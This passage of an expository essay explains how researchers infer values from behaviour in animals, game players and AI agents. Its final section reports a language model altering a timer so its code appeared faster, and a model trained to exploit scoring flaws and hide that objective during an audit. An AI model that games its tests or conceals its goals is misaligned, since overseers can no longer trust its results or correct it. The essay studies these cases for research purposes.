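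A prior also has to be open to correction. Suppose an observer thinks it four times as likely that the fat-storing animal has a taste for storing 10 units as that it wants only offspring and somehow knows about ancestral winters. The animal then learns for certain that the coming winter requires 6 units, and cuts its stores to 6. If an animal with the taste would do this 10 per cent of the time and one without it 80 per cent, the odds go from 4 to 1 in favour of the taste to 2 to 1 against it. An observer who had treated the evolutionary argument as conclusive would have had to explain the result away.

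Evolutionary arguments do fail in this way. For example, Sznycer and his co-authors found that seeing one's father with a newborn had no effect on help. Such priors also depend on what researchers believe about ancestral life, and they are little help in inferring values that people have learned from a mass culture.

### Mice whose goals change

The maze studies above assumed fixed rewards, but a thirsty mouse that finds water soon wants something else. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) developed a method for estimating rewards that change over time. They applied it to Rosenberg and colleagues' records of mice exploring for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were short of water and could drink at one end point. Another ten were not short of water and had none in the maze.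 Each mouse made more than a hundred trips from its home cage.

Ashwood and colleagues describe a mouse's rewards with a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a number to every place. The reward for being in place s at time t is

r(s, t) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

where u₁ might be a map with its peak at the water and u₂ a map with its peak at home. The weights α change gradually as the mouse becomes less thirsty, more tired or more curious. Suppose the weight on water falls from 2 to 0.5 during a trip, while the weight on home rises from 0.5 to 2. A method that allowed only one fixed reward function might settle near the average of 1.25 for each, and would describe a mouse that was equally drawn to both places throughout.

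Without maps, an observer would have to estimate a separate reward for every place at every moment, or 1,250 numbers for a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps. Two maps and their weights require only 150. Ashwood and colleagues simulated 200 trips on such a grid with rewards they had chosen. They fitted the model to 80 per cent of the trips and recovered both the maps and the changing weights. A model with two maps predicted the remaining trips as well as a model with three.

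For the thirsty mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another centred on home. For the other group, it found a map that Ashwood and colleagues associate with exploration. This fits the idea that mice find exploring rewarding in itself, but the evidence for exploring as a goal is weaker than the evidence for drinking. A map with equal rewards everywhere would fit any behaviour, so an exploration map is informative only where it is uneven. A mouse that wandered in search of water or an exit might also produce such a map without liking new places.

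The changing weights do not necessarily mean that the mouse's values change. A fixed utility function can give water a high value when the mouse is thirsty and a low one when it is not, as in Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulated animals. Thirst is not one of the method's inputs, so its effects have to appear in the weights. The method also calculates the mouse's plans as though the present weights would last, so if a mouse went to the water early because it expected to be thirsty later, the inferred weights would tend to suggest that it was already thirsty.

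Later studies changed these assumptions. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports that abrupt switches between goals describe animals' decisions better than gradual change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke et al., 2025) also allows for switches, and lets both rewards and choices depend on what the animal has done before. On simulated and real data, its model outperformed models without this dependence.

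Better prediction does not show which part of the model is right. If a mouse that has just turned left tends to turn left again, it may find another left turn rewarding, or it may have a habit. For trips to the water, an experimenter could help separate the two with a devaluation test, by letting the mouse drink its fill beforehand. There is no equally simple way to satisfy a mouse's curiosity while leaving everything else the same.

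### What people would want everyone to do

Experiments with people can vary the payoffs of a game and ask the players what they expect, which makes it easier to separate values from beliefs. They are most useful when theory offers definite utility functions to compare. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull derived one such function from a model of selection in *Homo Moralis* (2013):

U = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

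Here π(x, y) is the player's own material payoff from doing x when the other player does y, so π(x, x) is the payoff if both do x. A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish, one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it, and one with κ in between compromises between the two.

The formula comes from asking how often people meet others like themselves. Suppose carriers of a rare inherited preference do x while everyone else does y, and a carrier meets another carrier with probability σ. The carrier's average material payoff is then (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x), the same expression with σ in place of κ. Alger and Weibull proved that, under certain conditions, selection favours people with κ equal to σ when players cannot see one another's preferences. For siblings who inherit their preferences from one parent or the other, σ is 1/2. If people meet at random, σ is 0 and selection favours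 selfishness, just as it removes gratitude from the trust game when nobody can recognise who is grateful.

A person with a positive κ can be hard to distinguish from an altruist, who adds some fraction α of the other player's payoff to their own. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who is sure the other will cooperate has to choose between a payoff of 2 and one of 3. Both the moral player and the altruist will cooperate if their κ or α is above 1/2, and exploit the other player if it is below. The two come apart if the victim of exploitation loses 1 instead of getting 0:

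| Player | Victim gets 0: cooperate / exploit | Victim gets −1: cooperate / exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist, α = 0.4 | 2.8 / 3.0 | 2.8 / 2.6 |
| Moral, κ = 0.4 | 2.0 / 2.2 | 2.0 / 2.2 |

The altruist starts to cooperate because exploitation now does more harm, while the moral player keeps exploiting because the result of everyone doing so has not changed. The player's behaviour in one game would have fit both candidates, but behaviour across the two games rules one out, provided that the player's beliefs stay the same.

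Beliefs about others matter because even a selfish person may cooperate. In the trust game, for example, a selfish truster will help if most partners seem likely to repay. Miettinen, Kosfeld, Weibull et al. (2020) therefore asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices when comparing six utility functions in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*. In this game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. Each participant chose a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection, and estimated how others would respond.

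Each participant thus had eight possible plans, and a flexible enough utility function could fit them all. To correct for this flexibility, Miettinen and colleagues scored each model by the share of participants whose behaviour it fits minus the share of possible behaviour it allows. A model that fits 80 per cent of participants but allows half of all possible behaviour scores 0.3, while one that fits 60 per cent but allows a tenth scores 0.5. The models differed clearly in how much they explained, after allowing for the number of adjustable parameters, and the best accounted for about 80 per cent of behaviour.

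The participants tended to think that others would behave as they did, and they were too optimistic about how others would treat them. The first bias makes morality harder to measure, because Alger and Weibull's formula also gives the expected payoff of a selfish person who thinks the other player will copy them with probability κ and otherwise do y. A person who cooperates may therefore hold a moral value or a mistaken belief, and only measuring beliefs separately can help to tell which.

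In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Boris van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) went further by having each participant play many games, including prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games (in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it). This gave them enough choices from each person to estimate moral concern as well as attitudes to earning more or less than the other player. Participants varied considerably, but two or three types described them fairly well, and moral concern helped explain their choices.

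This is better evidence than a single game could give, because the same few numbers have to fit a person's behaviour in every game. But it still depends on which motives the researchers included in the model. If someone cooperated because they disliked breaking implicit promises, the model would have to represent that as some mixture of morality and concern about payoffs. Even a perfect estimate of κ wouldn't show whether it describes a terminal value or a decision rule, because a selfish person who treated their own choice as a guide to what similar people will do could follow the same formula.

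### Agents with a known training reward

Biologists have to reconstruct what selection favoured, but engineers who train an artificial agent know what they rewarded. They can therefore check whether the agent pursues that reward or something that accompanied it during training. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents to play a video game in which the reward was a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Agents did this much less often if the coin had been elsewhere in a few per cent of their training levels, as one would expect if the original training had not distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

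More capable systems can get a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the research organisation METR, reports that when OpenAI's language model o3 was asked to speed up a program, it altered the timer so that it always showed a fast result. This counts against the idea that the model just wanted a faster program, but it does not establish that the model wanted reward for its own sake, because the model may have learned a habit of satisfying whatever test it could find.

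Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit invented flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the model's objective without knowing how it had acquired it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, failed. Knowledge of the training data helped much as knowledge of ancestral conditions helps a biologist, although four teams and one deliberately planted objective are a small sample.

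Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), also estimated utility functions for language models, without assuming that these functions match the training reward. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, gave each outcome an average utility and some random variation, and looked for the numbers that best predicted the choices. For example, if the utilities of two outcomes each have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by 1, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 76 per cent of the time. Larger models chose more consistently, and a utility function fitted their choices better. The fitted numbers implied that certain models valued lives in some countries more than lives in others.

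Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised such methods in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that small changes in how a question was presented could shift models' stated preferences, and that forcing a choice between two options could make a model appear to have a preference when it would mostly have chosen a neutral option if given one. If a model slightly favours one country when it has to pick, the cause may be a value, an association between words or a bias towards the first answer listed.

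Option order alone cannot explain the consistency of larger models, because answers that depended only on order would not produce a stable ranking once researchers had asked each question in both orders. But the criticism does limit what the ranking describes, because the models chose between sentences about hypothetical outcomes, with no consequences. To test whether the utilities fitted to a model's answers also predict its actions, researchers would have to give it tasks in which its choices have consequences, and vary the wording and the available options.
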